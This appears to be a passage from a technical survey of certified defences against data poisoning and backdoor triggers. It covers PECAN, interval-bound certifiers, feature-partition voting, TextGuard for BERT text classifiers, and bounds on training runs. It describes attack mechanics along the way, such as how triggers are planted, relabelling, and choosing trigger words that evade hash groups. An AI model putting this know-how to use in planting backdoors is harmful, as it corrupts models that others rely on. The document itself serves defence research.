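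| Certified for the winner | Abstentions | Insertions or deletions covered | Modified examples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 17 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 30 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 25 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 22 | 18 | No certificate | No certificate |

The last column is about half the one before it because a modified example counts as one deletion and one insertion, which can affect two parts.

The worst case is often too pessimistic. For it to occur, a single trigger would have to fool all the abstaining networks, but the certifier checks each network separately and may fail on a different trigger for each. It can also fail when no harmful trigger exists, because its bounds are loose.

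With more than two labels, the PECAN paper's formula can overstate the radius. It uses the label with the second-largest number of votes overall as the runner-up, but a third label may have more certified votes. Suppose the winner has twelve certified votes, the runner-up has one certified vote and four from abstaining networks, and a third label has three certified votes. The formula gives a radius of 3. But three changes could move three votes from the winner to the third label, leaving the winner with nine. The third label would then have ten votes if the four abstaining networks also switched to it. The proof works if N₂ is instead the largest number of certified votes for any rival, which reduces the radius in this example to 2. The malware results are unaffected because that task has only two labels.

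### Why the check has to be on each model

In the earlier example of nine malware detectors, the triggered file got eight votes for "benign" and one for "malicious". An evasion certificate for the whole ensemble could pass even though the attack had succeeded.

PECAN would not have certified that prediction. Three of the eight "benign" votes came from networks that classify the clean file as malicious and switched to "benign" only because of the trigger. The clean file is within the trigger budget of the triggered one, so no valid certifier can certify those three votes. That leaves at most five certified votes for "benign", one for "malicious" and three abstentions, and 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 gives a radius of 0. The attacker had inserted one file, which exceeds that radius.

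In general, the defender does not know which networks the attacker has poisoned, but all except r of them are the same as if they had been trained on the clean data. If one of these unpoisoned networks has a certificate around the triggered input, it therefore casts the same vote on the clean input.

### CROWN-IBP and the trigger budget

PECAN's trigger budget comes entirely from the certifier, so if the certifier covers one changed feature, PECAN does too. The formula for the radius does not include the trigger's size or shape.

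Most experiments used CROWN-IBP as the certifier. A separate team, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, built it from two older techniques in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). One is interval arithmetic, in which the certifier starts with the range of values that the trigger budget allows for each input feature and carries these ranges forward through the network. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ has a value between 0.2 and 0.8. At the last layer, the certifier subtracts each other label's score from the predicted label's score. If the lower bound on every difference is above zero, no trigger within the budget can change the label.

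Intervals are quick to compute but can be far too wide, because they ignore how the values of different neurons are related. Suppose two neurons both copy x₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

CROWN-IBP tightens the result with a second pass, which starts from the score difference and works backwards to the input. The obstacle is the ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative values with zero. If the forward pass shows that a neuron's value z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU's output satisfies

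αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. Substituting these straight lines for every such ReLU turns the whole network into a single linear function of the input that never exceeds the true score difference. Both copies of x₁ now appear in the same formula and cancel. The minimum of a linear function is easy to find. For a feature-flip budget of s, it comes from changing the s features that can lower the function the most.

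For each label, the backward pass takes about as long as one ordinary prediction. The original CROWN method runs this pass for every neuron in the network, which gives tighter bounds but takes far longer.

CROWN-IBP is also a training method. It adjusts the weights to reduce an upper bound on the error over all inputs within the budget, so the network becomes easier to certify. PECAN trains its networks this way, which reduces abstentions but lowers accuracy. The CROWN-IBP paper tested a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on CIFAR10 with a budget that let every colour value change by up to 2 of 256 levels. The network classified 71.5% of the test images correctly and certified 54.0%. It had trained on the whole dataset, whereas a PECAN network for CIFAR10 trains on 1,000 images or fewer.

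PECAN's trigger budget depends on the certifier and its settings. Zhang and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with a limit on how much each pixel value could change, and certified accuracy was similar to that for one changed feature. On MNIST the limit was 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. A trigger that shifts all 784 pixels by that much has an L2 length of 2.8, well above the limit of 1 in Rose and Oprea's MNIST experiments. But PECAN's limit does not allow any pixel to change from black to white.

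### Patches and moving triggers

For larger patches, Zhang and colleagues replaced CROWN-IBP with PatchGuard++. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, start from an image network in which each internal feature depends on only a small square of the image, for instance 33 by 33 pixels. A patch can therefore corrupt only the features whose squares overlap it. If a patch is p pixels wide, each square is r pixels wide and neighbouring squares are s pixels apart, the corrupted features fit in a window of

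⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features on each side. For a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel squares and a spacing of 8 pixels, that is 8 features.

The defence slides a mask of this size over the feature map and classifies the image again at every position. It raises an alert if a masked prediction is confident and differs from the unmasked one. Suppose every masked prediction for a clean image is confident and correct. Wherever an attacker then puts a patch, one mask position hides all the corrupted features, so the prediction there is still confident and correct. Either the unmasked prediction is also correct or the defence raises an alert.

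On ImageNette, Xiang and Mittal proved this for 91.8% of test images against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with 96.1% accuracy on unmodified images. Such a patch contains about 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, far more than a feature-by-feature certificate could cover. The proof relies on the changed pixels all being in one place, so it doesn't cover an attacker who scatters the same number of pixels.

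PECAN's argument requires an untouched network to give the same label with and without the trigger, but PatchGuard++ also allows an alert when a patch is present. For patches, the combination can therefore guarantee at most that the label stays the same or an alert is raised. Zhang and colleagues set the confidence threshold to 1 for patches on MNIST. Under the alert rule that Xiang and Mittal published, this switches the check off, because no masked prediction can have confidence above 1. PECAN then never abstains and is the same as deep partition aggregation.

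Some attackers vary the trigger, moving the patch or changing its pattern from one input to the next. PECAN handles this without adjustment because altered training examples can contain anything, and the certifier checks each test input for every trigger within the budget, wherever it appears. The trigger in the test input therefore doesn't have to resemble anything in the training data for the proof to hold.

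### One changed feature: PECAN and BagFlip

Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip for triggers that change one feature. With n parts, the radius is at most n/2 insertions or deletions, or n/4 modified examples, as in deep partition aggregation.

| Dataset | Parts | Training examples per part | Most modified examples PECAN could cover | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 100 | 150 (0.25%) | 5.0 hours |
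| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 300 (0.5%) | 5.9 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 750 (1.25%) | 10.5 hours |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 1,000 | 12 (0.024%) | 0.6 hours |
| CIFAR10 | 100 | 500 | 25 (0.05%) | 0.6 hours |
| EMBER | 200 | 3,000 | 50 (0.008%) | 1.3 hours |
| EMBER | 400 | 1,500 | 100 (0.017%) | 0.6 hours |

In the 2024 revision's MNIST results, neither PECAN nor BagFlip was better at every poisoning level. PECAN certified more test images than BagFlip up to 0.23% poisoning with 600 parts, 0.39% with 1,200 and 0.63% with 3,000. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip certified some images and PECAN certified none. In the 2023 version, the largest ensemble had 2,000 parts, and BagFlip beat it at every poisoning level. Certified training is sensitive to settings such as the number of passes through the data, so the poisoning level at which BagFlip overtakes PECAN probably depends on tuning as well as on the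 methods.

The percentages also understate PECAN's guarantees, because its attacker can replace whole images and their labels instead of changing one pixel in each. At 0.63% poisoning, the attacker can replace 378 images or insert 756.

On CIFAR10 and EMBER, where BagFlip certifies almost nothing, PECAN certifies significantly more test inputs at every poisoning level in the comparison, with similar ordinary accuracy. But its certificates still cover only a tiny amount of poisoning, at most 25 altered photographs out of 50,000 on CIFAR10 and 100 altered programs out of 600,000 on EMBER.

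The malware attack of Severi and colleagues used 6,000 poisoned files. If the attacker inserted all of them, a certificate covering the attack would require at least 12,000 networks, each trained on about 50 files, and all their votes would have to be certified and agree. If the attacker modified existing files instead, it would require 24,000 networks trained on 25 files each. For a weaker version of the attack, with 0.1% poisoning, Zhang and colleagues had to divide the training data into 3,000 parts.

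PECAN is also faster than BagFlip, which needed eight hours to prepare its lookup table for MNIST. PECAN puts three counts into a formula and certifies an input in seconds. Rose and Oprea narrowed this gap by finding a faster formula for BagFlip's certificates. PECAN's certifier also has to check every network for each new input.

### Small networks and small training sets

That check is quick only for simple networks. The one-feature experiments used fully connected networks with four layers because CROWN-IBP abstains more often on deeper and more complex designs. More precise certifiers can handle larger networks but take longer. Zhang and colleagues applied one of them, αβ-CROWN, to a hundred ResNets (a standard type of deep image network) and needed 42 minutes to certify a single input from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. At that rate, about 25 seconds per network, certifying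 10,000 images would take more than nine months. Zhang and colleagues suggest sharing intermediate proof results between the networks, since all of them are checked on the same input.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* avoids this drawback by combining deep partition aggregation with Gaussian noise on the test input. This method treats each network as a black box, so it works with networks that no certifier can analyse, but it has the same limit as PECAN on how much poisoning it can certify against.

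The shortage of data is worse where labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. When the attacker could alter both labels and links, the data were too sparse to split into more than about ten parts. Letting the models supply extra labels and links raised ordinary accuracy by 15% to 20%, but the method still certified hardly any predictions against even one poisoned label or link.

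Voting can defend in practice against attacks much larger than its certificates can cover. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data used to fine-tune a language model. An ensemble of 20 models can tolerate at most ten changed parts, so no certificate of this kind could cover the attack. For one target, the attack still succeeded only 1.5% of the time against the ensemble, compared with 35.7% against a single model.

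One reason for the gap is that PECAN, like deep partition aggregation, treats a network as compromised once its part of the training data contains a single altered example. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each network can withstand. An attacker may then need several changes to flip one vote, and the method obtained stronger guarantees from a few large parts than from many small ones. It covers only changed labels and requires very wide networks. Extending it to backdoors would require a bound on how a single network responds to poisoned data and a trigger together.

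## Splitting features or words among models: FPA and TextGuard

Deep partition aggregation and PECAN give each model a small share of the training examples, so an attacker who marks enough examples can affect every model. Feature partition aggregation (FPA), introduced by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, instead gives every model all the examples but only some of the features. (The ℓ0 distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ.) A trigger that always changes the same few features can affect only the models that use those features, even if it appears in every training example.

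### How FPA votes

The training data can be viewed as a table with a row for each example, a column for each feature and a final column of labels. Deep partition aggregation divides the rows among the models. FPA divides the feature columns into T disjoint sets and trains one model on each set, together with all the labels. For each input, every model uses only its own features and votes.

Suppose the attacker alters r features in the training data, the test input or both. Each feature belongs to one model, so the training data and input of at least T − r models are unchanged. With a fixed random seed, these models cast the same votes as before. In the worst case, the other r models all switch from the winning label to the runner-up. As in deep partition aggregation, each switch narrows the gap by two, so the certified radius is half the gap, rounded down after the same adjustment for ties.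 Here the radius counts features, and a single radius covers both the poisoning and the trigger. This joint certificate needs neither noise nor a separate check on each model.

Suppose nine malware detectors each read a separate set of a file's features, and seven vote "malicious" and two "benign". The gap is five votes, so the radius is two features. An attacker sets two features to fixed values in every harmless training file and in the malicious test file. At most two models read those features. Even if both switch to "benign", "malicious" still wins by five votes to four.

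To change a third vote, the attacker has to alter a feature that belongs to a third model. That would exceed the radius, whether the change is in one training file, in all of them or only in the test file. The attacker can still combine poison and a trigger against the vote, as in the earlier attack on nine detectors, but here the features altered by either count toward the same limit.

### What the budget counts

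FPA counts the union of the altered feature positions. If the attacker changes the top-left pixel in 50,000 training images and in the test image, FPA counts one position. The table compares FPA with two earlier methods for a four-pixel trigger on MNIST, assuming that the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and that the test image carries the trigger in one of the places used in training.

| Attack | FeatFlip: changed entries | PECAN: insertions and deletions | FPA: altered positions |
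|---|---|---|---|
| Same four pixels in 600 images | 2,404 | 1,200 | 4 |
| Same four pixels in all 60,000 images | 240,004 | 120,000 | 4 |
| Patch in ten separate places across 600 images | 2,404 | 1,200 | 40 |

PECAN also needs a certifier that covers four changed pixels in the test image. The malware trigger of Severi and colleagues counts as eight changes for FPA, compared with 48,008 for FeatFlip.

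The last row of the table shows the weakness of this way of counting. An attacker who moves the patch from image to image soon uses up the budget, even with few poisoned images. If the patch can appear anywhere, the union may include every pixel. PECAN, by contrast, covers triggers that move or change, but only when the attacker has altered few examples.

FPA also does not cover inserted or deleted examples. Every model trains on every row, so a new row could change all the votes.

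Hammoudeh and Lowd designed FPA for data that come from several parties, such as readings from a network of sensors. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and every later input. A certificate that covers only a limited number of poisoned examples is useless against this attack, whereas FPA counts the sensor as one feature.

The defender has to keep the features separate throughout. If the software rescaled each image by its average brightness before splitting it, one altered pixel would change every model's input. The same problem arises if the defender uses poisoned data to assign features to models, because the attacker could then influence the split.

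### When the attacker also changes labels

The main guarantee assumes that the training labels are unchanged. Every model trains on all the labels, so in the worst case a single wrong label could change every vote. The malware attack of Severi and colleagues meets this assumption, but BadNets does not, because it relabels the images it marks.

In their supplement, Hammoudeh and Lowd prove two extensions that allow changed labels. The first divides both the features and the examples among the models, so each model trains only on its own features of its own share of the examples. The second gives each model its features for all the examples but only the labels for its share, so the model learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together. This loses less information than the first. In both extensions, a changed label affects only one model, and the radius formula stays the same. The budget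 becomes the number of altered feature positions plus the number of changed labels.

This protects against far fewer poisoned examples, because each changed label counts separately. A four-pixel trigger in 600 relabelled MNIST images uses 604 units of the budget. FPA needs at least one feature for each model, so on MNIST it can use at most 784 models and certify a radius of at most 392. Even with a unanimous vote, it could not certify a prediction against an attacker who changes 1% of the labels.

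For the extensions, the assignment of examples to models must also be fixed. The supplement writes the assignment as a function of an example's features and label, as in deep partition aggregation. But if the assignment actually depended on them, an attacker who altered one feature in every row could reshuffle the examples among all the models. Assigning examples by row number avoids this, and it is safe here because the attacker cannot insert or delete rows.

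### A second round of voting

When there are more than two labels, the ordinary radius ignores models that voted for neither of the top two. Hammoudeh and Lowd use these models in a run-off, a voting rule that Rezaei and colleagues introduced for deep partition aggregation. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes, and in the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

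Their example has four models and three labels, with ties going to the lower-numbered label.

| Model | Score for label 0 | Score for label 1 | Score for label 2 | First vote | Run-off vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Label 0 wins the first round with two votes, while labels 1 and 2 get one each. One switched vote could put another label ahead, so the ordinary radius is 0. In the run-off, label 0 beats label 1 by three votes to one. One altered feature can at worst produce a tie, which label 0 wins, so the radius rises to 1.

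An attacker can change the run-off's result by pushing the winner out of the top two, or by getting a rival into the second round and making it win there. The certified radius is the smaller of the numbers of altered features that the prediction can withstand in these two cases. The run-off needs no retraining, and it raised the best median radius from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

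### How many features FPA can certify

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FPA on two image datasets and two tables of numerical data. On CIFAR10, they count all three colour channels of a pixel as one feature, whereas the BagFlip and PECAN experiments count each channel separately. The models for Weather are trained on about three million records to predict temperature, and those for Ames are trained on 2,637 past sales to predict house prices. On both of these datasets, FPA returns the median of the models' predictions. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or within 15% of the true price, and the certificate proves that it stays within that range.

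The table compares FPA with randomized ablation, a method that certifies robustness to evasion by classifying up to 100,000 copies of each input, each with all but a few randomly chosen features hidden. The median radius counts misclassified inputs as failures. A median of 13 therefore means that on at least half of the test images, FPA's prediction is correct and provably unchanged by altering any 13 pixels.

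| | CIFAR10 | MNIST | Weather | Ames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,024 | 784 | 128 | 352 |
| FPA models | 115 | 60 | 21 | 21 |
| FPA median radius | 13 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| FPA accuracy | 62.4% | 87.2% | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of one model with all features | 95.4% | 99.6% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| Randomized ablation, median radius | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Randomized ablation, accuracy | 64.7% | 93.1% | 75.2% | 67.2% |

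FPA has the larger median on all four datasets, even though randomized ablation covers only changes to the test input. A defender who needs only randomized ablation's median can use fewer FPA models and get better accuracy (75.0% instead of 64.7% on CIFAR10, and 96.1% instead of 93.1% on MNIST).

Part of the advantage on Weather and Ames comes from the choice of model. FPA used decision trees, which do not work with randomized ablation's hidden features. With linear models, which randomized ablation used on these datasets, FPA's medians fall to 3 on Weather and 2 on Ames. The Ames results are less precise because the test set has only 293 houses.

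FPA certifies a CIFAR10 prediction in about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation, because it runs each of its 115 models only once. Training those models takes about ten times as long as training randomized ablation's single model.

#### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy is much lower than with a single model, especially on photographs. With 115 models, each model receives about nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR10 image, with the rest set to zero. Adding models raises the maximum radius but gives each model less information.

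| Models on CIFAR10 | Pixels per model | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 91.8% | 2 |
| 25 | 41 | 78.6% | 8 |
| 55 | 19 | 70.3% | 11 |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 13 |
| 250 | 4 | 53.5% | 5 |

With 250 models, accuracy is so close to 50% that the median certified radius falls sharply, although the method can still certify large radii for some images.

Certified accuracy also depends on how the pixels are divided among the models. Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each model pixels at regular intervals across the image, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Compared with dividing the pixels at random, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 11.9 on MNIST. Regular spacing works badly when the number of models equals the width of the image, because each model then receives a single column of pixels.

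With 180 models, FPA certified 41.0% of CIFAR10 test images against changes to 25 pixels. The attacker can change those pixels in the test image and in all 50,000 training images. PECAN's CIFAR10 certificates cover at most 25 altered training images, but the attacker can replace those images and their labels completely, so neither guarantee implies the other.

Hammoudeh and Lowd name RAB as the only earlier defence that covers poisoning, evasion and backdoors together. But RAB's certificates do not cover the trigger in the test input, while those of FeatFlip and BagFlip do. FPA's real advance is a guarantee that does not weaken as the attacker adds the same trigger to more examples.

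### Splitting sentences by word: TextGuard

FPA assumes that each feature stays in the same position across examples, as a pixel or a sensor reading does. This assumption fails for text because inserting a word moves every later word by one position, and the attacker can insert the trigger word anywhere.

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits text by the words themselves. A hash function assigns each word to one of m groups, so a given word always belongs to the same group. TextGuard cuts every training sentence into m pieces, one for each group, and gives each piece the label of the whole sentence. It trains one classifier on each group's pieces. To classify a new text, it cuts the text in the same way, has each classifier label its own group's piece, and takes a vote.

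TextGuard also sorts the words in each piece into a fixed order. Without sorting, an attacker could use an unusual word order as a trigger that could affect every classifier. The following example uses the sentence "the plot is thin but the cast is good", three groups, and the nonsense word "cf" as the trigger, with words sorted alphabetically for simplicity.

| Group | Piece without the trigger | Piece with "cf" inserted |
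|---|---|---|
| 1 | cast the the thin | cast the the thin |
| 2 | good plot | cf good plot |
| 3 | but is is | but is is |

Only the second classifier receives "cf", in training or in use. It may learn that "cf" indicates a positive review, but the other two classifiers can outvote it.

### What TextGuard proves

A trigger with s distinct words reaches at most s groups, however often each word is repeated. The certified trigger size is therefore again half the gap between the winner and the runner-up, with the same adjustment for ties. TextGuard can certify at most one trigger word with three groups, two with five, three with seven and four with nine. The limit does not depend on how many training texts contain the trigger.

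The attacker in the proof can insert the trigger words anywhere and rearrange the other words. As with FPA, the guarantee does not cover adding whole new texts, because their words could reach every group. The attacker also cannot delete or replace ordinary words, although the proof could allow this if the budget counted each of those words too.

Every distinct trigger word used across all the texts counts toward the budget, so varying the trigger uses more of it. In one standard attack, the attacker puts one nonsense word from a list of four in each poisoned text. All four words count toward the budget because, across the training texts, they can poison up to four classifiers. A trigger phrase uses several words at once.

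#### Changed labels again

Pei and colleagues consider two kinds of poisoning. In one, the clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already have the target label. Against this attack, TextGuard gives a full joint guarantee, meaning that training on the poisoned data and testing on the triggered text gives the same label as training on the clean data and testing on the clean text.

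In a mixed-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to texts of any class and gives them all the target label. TextGuard's baseline for this attack is training data without the trigger but with the attacker's labels. The certificate therefore proves that the trigger does no additional damage, but it doesn't cover the damage from the wrong labels. RAB's treatment of labels has the same gap.

Pei and colleagues measure that damage by relabeling a random share of the training texts as the target class and training on the result. The certified accuracies therefore apply to random choices of text. An attacker who chose the texts more carefully might lower accuracy further without using a trigger.

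The classifiers are versions of BERT, a language model that others had trained on a large collection of text. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, as in RAB's experiments.

### Certified accuracy by trigger length

The most detailed results are for HSOL, a dataset of short texts that are either toxic or normal. The table shows certified accuracy with seven groups. The first column of figures shows ordinary accuracy, without a trigger.

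| Attack | No trigger | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, any share poisoned | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| Mixed-label, 10% poisoned | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| Mixed-label, 20% poisoned | 51.5% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| Mixed-label, 30% poisoned | 39.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 3.5% |

At 10% poisoning, a single BERT classifier with standard training classified 96.9% of these texts correctly without a trigger, but only 0.1% with a one-word trigger. TextGuard's certificates are therefore useful against a one-word trigger, but the method considerably lowers accuracy, and the certificates become weak against three-word triggers. An average HSOL text has only 14 words, so splitting it into seven groups leaves about two words for each classifier.

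These figures include only test texts outside the attacker's target class. The target here is "toxic", so all the test texts are normal. A classifier that called every text normal would score 100% in every column, which makes it hard to judge how well the certified classifier would find toxic texts.

Pei and colleagues also compared TextGuard with deep partition aggregation and bagging on all three datasets. TextGuard used three groups, and the attack was mixed-label with a one-word trigger. The last column gives the better result from the two earlier methods.

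| Dataset | Training / test texts | Average words | TextGuard, 1% poisoned | TextGuard, 10% poisoned | Earlier methods, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 6,920 / 1,821 | 19 | 39.0% | 36.2% | 0% |
| HSOL (toxic or normal texts) | 5,823 / 2,485 | 14 | 62.3% | 60.1% | 12.4% |
| AG's News (four news topics) | 108,000 / 7,600 | 38 | 75.9% | 75.0% | 0% |

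At 10% poisoning, deep partition aggregation and bagging certified nothing on any dataset. The comparison shows how much TextGuard gains when many texts carry the same word, but the guarantees differ. The two earlier methods allow the attacker to rewrite whole training texts and their labels, but they don't cover a trigger in the test text. TextGuard covers the trigger, but it limits the attacker's changes to a few words and takes the labels as given.

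#### A bound for the whole test set

The HSOL figures by trigger length are lower bounds on accuracy over the whole test set, a weaker guarantee than a certificate for each prediction. If every triggered text contains the same three words, those words always reach the same three of the seven groups. For each of the 35 possible choices of three groups, Pei and colleagues assume the worst about those three classifiers and count the texts that the vote must still classify correctly. They report the lowest result.

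For the clean-label attack, this raises the three-word figure from 10.8% to 15.3% and the two-word figure from 33.3% to 40.0%. But a user cannot tell from the higher figures which predictions are safe, and the figures do not apply if the attacker uses different words for different texts.

The choice of hash function also affects the results, because it determines which words share a group. Across three standard functions, certified accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 64.2% for one trigger word and from 15.3% to 19.2% for three. All three functions are public, so an attacker can choose trigger words that fall into separate groups.

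### Keeping word order without a proof

Splitting and sorting remove much of a sentence's meaning. In "not a bad journey at all", the words "not" and "bad" may go to different classifiers, and even if they stay together, sorting discards their original order. Pei and colleagues expect the method to work less well on tasks that depend more on context, such as answering questions.

TextGuard therefore also has a version that gives up the guarantee. This version keeps the words of each training piece in their original order and lets every classifier read the whole test text. It splits only the suspected trigger words among the classifiers and gives all other words to every classifier. To find suspicious words, it trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned data and looks for words that strongly affect that classifier's internal representation of many texts. The proof no longer applies because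 the trigger in the test text now reaches every classifier, as does any trigger word in the training data that the search misses.

On HSOL with 10% mixed-label poisoning, this version classified 91% of ordinary texts correctly. It gave the attacker's target label to 12% of texts with a nonsense-word trigger, compared with 99.8% for standard training. It still classified 77% of triggered texts correctly when the trigger had three words, each in a different group. Pei and colleagues compare this 77% with the certified figure of 12.3%, but the two numbers describe different classifiers, so the gap between them does not measure how pessimistic the certificate is.

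### Smoothing for text

The noise-based methods do not extend easily to attacks that insert words. RAB could add Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent words in a language model, but Pei and colleagues point out that its guarantee would not cover an attacker who inserts whole words. In 2024, Sun, Sen and Ruan proposed the defence CROWD, which *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* describes as a randomized-smoothing approach tailored to language tasks.

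## Bounding every model that poisoned data could produce

Most of the certificates so far treat training as a black box. PECAN examines each network after training, but it assumes that a single altered example can change the network in any way. Another approach, which uses no voting or noise, follows one training run step by step and records the range of values an attacker could have given each parameter (each number the network learns). These ranges define a set of models that includes every model the attacker could have produced. If every model in the set gives the same label to every input within the trigger budget, the joint guarantee holds.

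The set also includes the model that clean data would have produced. An evasion certificate for one trained network, such as one from CROWN-IBP, does not cover that model, so it cannot rule out a successful backdoor.

### FullCert: one interval for every number

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) applies this idea to small neural networks. The attacker it considers may change every feature of every training example by up to ε, the poisoning budget, and every feature of the test input by up to ε′. The attacker cannot change labels or add or remove examples.

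FullCert extends the interval arithmetic of CROWN-IBP's first pass to every operation in the training run. A feature with value x becomes the interval [x − ε, x + ε]. The parameters start as single values because the defender chooses the initialization.

A model with a single parameter w shows how this works. It gives an input x the score wx and predicts label 1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. Training starts at w = 0 and uses one example, with x = 1 and label 1. Each step reduces the squared error ½(wx − 1)² by subtracting 0.1 times its gradient, x(wx − 1), from w. The attacker may change x by up to 0.1.

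| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| w before the step | 0 | 0.090 to 0.110 |
| wx − 1 | −1 | −0.919 to −0.879 |
| Gradient | −1.1 to −0.9 | −1.011 to −0.791 |
| w after the step | 0.090 to 0.110 | 0.169 to 0.211 |

Suppose training stops here and the test input is 0.5, with a trigger budget of 0.1. The modified input then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score lies between 0.068 and 0.127. Every possible score is positive, so no combination of poison and trigger within the budgets can change the label. For a test input of 0.05, the score range is −0.011 to 0.032, which includes both signs, so there is no certificate.

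The final interval for w is wider than necessary because interval arithmetic in effect allows x to be 0.9 in one place and 1.1 in another. The attacker has to choose one value of x for the whole run, which limits w to between 0.173 and 0.207.

### Why the intervals keep widening

Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so a parameter's interval never shrinks during training, even when the attacker's real influence is fading.

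Suppose w lies between 0.9 and 1.1 later in training, and the remaining steps use an unaltered example with x = 1. The gradient is w − 1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval subtraction gives a range of 0.89 to 1.11 after one step. But the actual update is w − 0.1(w − 1) = 0.9w + 0.1, which narrows the range to between 0.91 and 1.09. After 50 such steps, the true range is 0.9995 to 1.0005, while the interval computation gives about −10.7 to 12.7.

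Lorenz and colleagues show that this can make training diverge once a parameter's interval contains its best value. The gradient could then point either way, so each step pushes both ends of the interval outwards. Training for fewer steps limits this widening. On a toy dataset, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1 increased certified accuracy from 71% to 75%, probably because training needed fewer steps.

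### What FullCert certified

The toy dataset, Two-Moons, consists of points in two interleaving half circles, with two features per point. At ε = ε′ = 0.001, FullCert trained a three-layer network from scratch and certified 75% of the test points. On MNIST-17, it certified 60% of the test images at ε = ε′ = 0.0001. Random guessing would classify about half correctly on either dataset. Certified accuracy was higher when the network had first trained on 100 examples known to be clean, but the defender must have such examples.

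Certified accuracy falls as the budget ε grows. With a two-layer network on Two-Moons, it averaged 82% at ε = 0.001, 72% at 0.01 and 37% at 0.1.

If pixels run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, which is 39 times the MNIST budget. An attacker who has to save the poisoned images in that format therefore cannot make any change small enough for the certificate to cover.

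The permitted changes to all 9,831 training images and the test image have a combined L2 length of only 0.28. Once RAB is repaired to count the test image, it covers all these changes whenever its radius exceeds 0.28, and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.23. FullCert's advantages over RAB are that it needs only one network, adds no noise and gives a deterministic proof, though its software does not control rounding errors, which Lorenz and colleagues expect to be negligible. Training with FullCert on Two-Moons took 7.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the same network without intervals.

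In a follow-up, *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) replace interval arithmetic within each training step with an exact optimization problem. The solver treats w as the same number wherever it appears, so in the example above it would find the correct range of 0.91 to 1.09. At ε = 0.01 on Two-Moons, certified accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.4%. But part of this gain may come from proving a weaker guarantee, because MIBP-Cert holds the test input fixed, while FullCert's certified accuracy also covers changes to it. MIBP-Cert also solves two optimization problems for every parameter at every step.

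### Limiting how many examples the attacker alters

FullCert assumes that the attacker can alter every example, which is unnecessarily pessimistic if only a few are suspect. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) limits the attacker to n examples in each batch, the group of examples used in one training step. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, also covers changed labels.

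Suppose a batch has four examples, each with a gradient of −1 for some parameter, and altering an example can move its gradient to anywhere between −1.5 and −0.5. If the attacker may alter all four, the average gradient lies in that same range. If the attacker may alter only one, the average lies between −1.125 and −0.875, or between −1.005 and −0.995 in a batch of 100. A fixed number of altered examples therefore has less effect on the average in a larger batch. In later steps, the gradients of unaltered examples are uncertain too, because earlier poison may have changed the model.

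For each parameter, the method assumes the attacker altered the n examples that affect that parameter most. These examples may differ between parameters, so the bounds allow for combinations of parameter values that no real attack could produce. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get useful guarantees, and the bounds are particularly loose with more than two classes.

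The bounds can also cover an attacker who replaces examples with arbitrary content if the defender caps the length of each example's gradient, as in DP-SGD. Without that cap, one extreme example could move the model any distance.

#### The backdoor certificate

The training bounds are the same for every type of attack. For poisoning without a trigger, the final check runs all possible models on the original test input. For a backdoor, it runs them on every input within the trigger budget, which gives a lower bound on accuracy when each test input may carry a trigger.

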